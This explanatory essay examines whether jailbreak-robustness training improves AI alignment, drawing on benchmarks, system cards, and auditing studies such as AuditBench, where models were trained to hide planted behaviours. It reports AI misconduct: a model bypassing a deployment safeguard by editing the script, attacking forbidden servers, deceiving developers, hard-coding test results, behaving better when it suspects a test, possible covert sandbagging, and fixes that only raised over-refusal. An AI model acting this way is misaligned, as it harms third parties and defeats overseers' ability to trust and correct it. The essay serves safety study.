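The 96% for reward hacking is less impressive than it looks. The benchmarks mostly describe a reward to a small model and check whether it chooses what earns the reward or what the user wants, or whether it tampers with a scoring guide. They do not measure whether a policy would learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their fixes would last through a lot of later reinforcement learning. The winning method also lowered the model's score on a school mathematics test by 10 points, and the test had too few questions for their check to reject a drop of that size.

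Chen and colleagues scored each of these models only on the failure it was meant to fix, and they acknowledge that a fix could have caused a different failure that they missed. They did not report how the model trained against jailbreaks scored on the reward hacking benchmarks, or how the model trained against reward hacking scored on the jailbreak benchmarks. These comparisons would be easy to run and would give direct evidence on whether the trained property transfers.

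The agents used different methods for each failure. For jailbreaks, they combined safety training with edits to the internal direction that controls refusal. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. These differences may only reflect what the agents had read, since they tended to follow the most common approach in the literature on each failure.

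#### A robustness method for deception

Techniques borrowed from adversarial robustness research are easier to find here. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 41% added adversarial material such as injected instructions, jailbreak strings or false premises to the training prompts.

Gemma-2-2B correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but may change its answer when a user offers a $200 tip for the answer he wants. The best method against deception trains the model to give its original answer whatever pressure the prompt adds. In the min-max formula, the pressure is $\delta$ and the model's unpressured answer is $y$, much as image researchers label an altered picture with the label of the unaltered one. To keep the model from learning to contradict everything, the agents paired prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true.

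Consistency training teaches a model to copy, under pressure, the answers it gives without pressure, so the copied answers are only as good as the originals. Chen and colleagues warn that this training can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has.

#### One benchmark or several

The agents' success depended on having several benchmarks. When a team optimized only one prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2.0% on another and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Three more teams each optimized a different jailbreak benchmark, and each improved on its own benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues tested the winning models on the three other refusal tests, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

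Some of the methods just made the model refuse more. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for methods that passed. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. So a higher jailbreak score may reflect a narrow trick or a general reluctance to help rather than a better goal. There is little reason to expect a fix to reduce reward hacking if it does not reliably carry over from one jailbreak benchmark to another.

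#### All ten at once

Chen and colleagues also ran two week-long searches on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, in which agents tried to improve ten behaviours together. This list differed from the earlier one and included deception, sycophancy and giving harmful help, but not reward hacking. In the smaller model's search, 116 of 340 trained models improved on all ten behaviours, as did 141 of 227 in the larger model's search.

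Harmful help was the behaviour that most often got worse, in 135 of the 340 and 51 of the 227, though nearly always by too little to be statistically significant. So a model can become more honest or less sycophantic while becoming slightly more willing to help with harm. The main conflict was with helpfulness. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests, and the best version that passed every check scored 22. These searches show that the behaviours are compatible, but not that fixing one fixes another, because the agents were rewarded for all ten.

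### Scores that improve together

Developers now publish jailbreak and misalignment results side by side in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's figures for Astra show improvement on both:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses cybersecurity jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Resists indirect prompt injection | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Tries to get round a denial by a safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
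| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a forbidden server during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causes harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The fifth test resembles the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and hid a second copy of the answer on a server that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI had not built training environments like this, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks.

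This penalty is one reason the table cannot show that jailbreak resistance improved Astra's goals. OpenAI changed its training data and grading to improve alignment, and separately trained against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Either set of changes could have worked without the other.

General capability is another possible cause. A more capable model may be better at recognizing that a story about a chemist is really a request for a recipe, and also at understanding that a warning applies to it. Suppose that jailbreak resistance $J$ and good behaviour $M$ both depend on capability $C$:

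$$J=aC+u,\qquad M=bC+v$$

If $u$ and $v$ are unrelated to each other and to $C$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(J,M)=ab\operatorname{Var}(C)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both positive, the two scores will rise together across models even if neither affects the other. Consistent with this, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in both resistance to misuse and most measures of alignment, but was less aligned than the company's more capable models.

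Capability does not always bring resistance, however. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked four versions of Tülu 3, an openly published model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. These are the shares of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded within ten attempts:

| Latest stage of training | Strings found with gradients | Prompts rewritten by another model | Ready-made templates |
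|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worked examples | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was hardest to jailbreak after training on the worked examples, and each later training stage made it easier to jailbreak. Safety training can also make a model more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another. Rewritten prompts succeeded 98% of the time against the ordinary version of Qwen3-4B and 75% of the time against a version with additional safety training, but gradient-guided strings succeeded 36% of the time against the ordinary version and 67% of the time against the safety-trained one.

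Resistance to attacks can also improve from one model to the next while alignment gets worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark, but that it regressed slightly on overall misaligned behaviour in the company's automated audit.

Astra itself still commits competent violations. The UK AI Security Institute gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts, Astra attacked targets outside the task, including by offering malicious code to open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected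 its behaviour.

In a simulation of work inside OpenAI, a user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed code branch. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception. No attacker was involved in either case, and better resistance to jailbreaks would not have helped.

Developers could tell these explanations apart by training two copies of a model, only one of them to resist jailbreaks, keeping the rest of the training the same, and counting each copy's unprompted violations. None of these system cards reports such a comparison.

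### Searching for goals with an auditor

Red-teaming can still help if it finds misaligned goals that developers then address by other means. Much of this work is now automated. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic researchers released in 2025, starts with a short written instruction about what to look for. An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario and talks with the model under test, adjusting to its replies. A judge model then reads and scores the conversation.

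In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak audits, the auditor had to invent a new way to disguise a harmful request. The judge scored each conversation by its worst behaviour, giving 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help. The auditor's search resembles the inner maximum in the min-max formula, with the judge's score in place of the loss $L$. But the auditor can explore whole situations rather than small changes to one input, so it can also look for misbehaviour that nobody requested. The UK institute tested Astra with a version of Petri.

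To test how well such tools work, researchers need models whose misbehaviour they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, all built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it.

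At first, many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used adversarial training to make them conceal it. An automated attacker searched for prompts that drew out a confession, another model rewrote the answers to remove it, and the researchers trained the target model on the rewritten answers. In a stronger version, they also penalized the original confessions. Robustness methods can therefore be used to make models hide their behaviour as well as to make them safer.

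An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then examined each target and made ten guesses about what the researchers had planted. It succeeded if any guess was right. Its success rate depended on its tools:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
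| Forcing the target's answers to begin in various ways | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the three most successful tools, a second model generated many different prompts for the investigator. Forcing the start of an answer is also a known way to jailbreak a model, so this technique clearly carried over from adversarial robustness research. Without the second model's help, it was no better than ordinary conversation.

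One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator used the tool that lets a model write the user's messages, the model surprisingly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave them a clue to the behavior.

Petri did badly overall partly because its standard instructions concentrate on dramatic situations, such as opportunities for sabotage. The investigator often followed up Petri's suggestions about self-preservation and neglected questions it would otherwise have asked. With Petri's summaries, the investigator recognized a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but its success with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37. Making targets more "honest" worked even worse, because they falsely admitted to misbehaviour.

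Clues were also easier to find than to interpret. One planted behaviour closely matched the coding assistant's failure. When the model faced an impossible problem, it wrote code that returned the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution. A tool that reads a model's activations detected concepts related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and failed to find the cheating.

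Training against confession made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs against models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% against models that had learned it from conversations and received stronger training. Against this second group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

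Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. But a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better. The figures are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often a company would catch a real misaligned goal.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds nothing shows that a particular auditor, with particular tools and a limited budget, did not get the model to misbehave in the situations it tried. How much this should reassure developers depends on how often the audit would have caught a bad model. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a hidden objective before the audit, and $s$ the probability that the audit would find it. If a model without one always passes, the probability after a clean result is

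$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If $s$ is 22.2%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, a clean audit lowers the probability only to about 16%. If $s$ is 86.6%, the rate for the best tool on one of the easier groups, the probability falls to about 3%. Developers do not know which figure applies to their model. Repeating the audit helps less than expected, because an auditor that overlooks a situation once may overlook it every time.

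The value of $s$ also falls if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports what it describes as very tentative experiments, including a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 had almost never cheated in most of the paper's tests, and a developer who looked only at those might have concluded that the problem was solved.

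The same doubt applies to Astra's clean results. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

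OpenAI has some evidence that suspicion of a test is not the only reason Astra commits fewer violations than Sol. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol. When it excluded tasks on which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer. But this check relies on the models' written reasoning, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there. Astra could also underperform on tests without getting caught when OpenAI told it to. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, OpenAI said that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."
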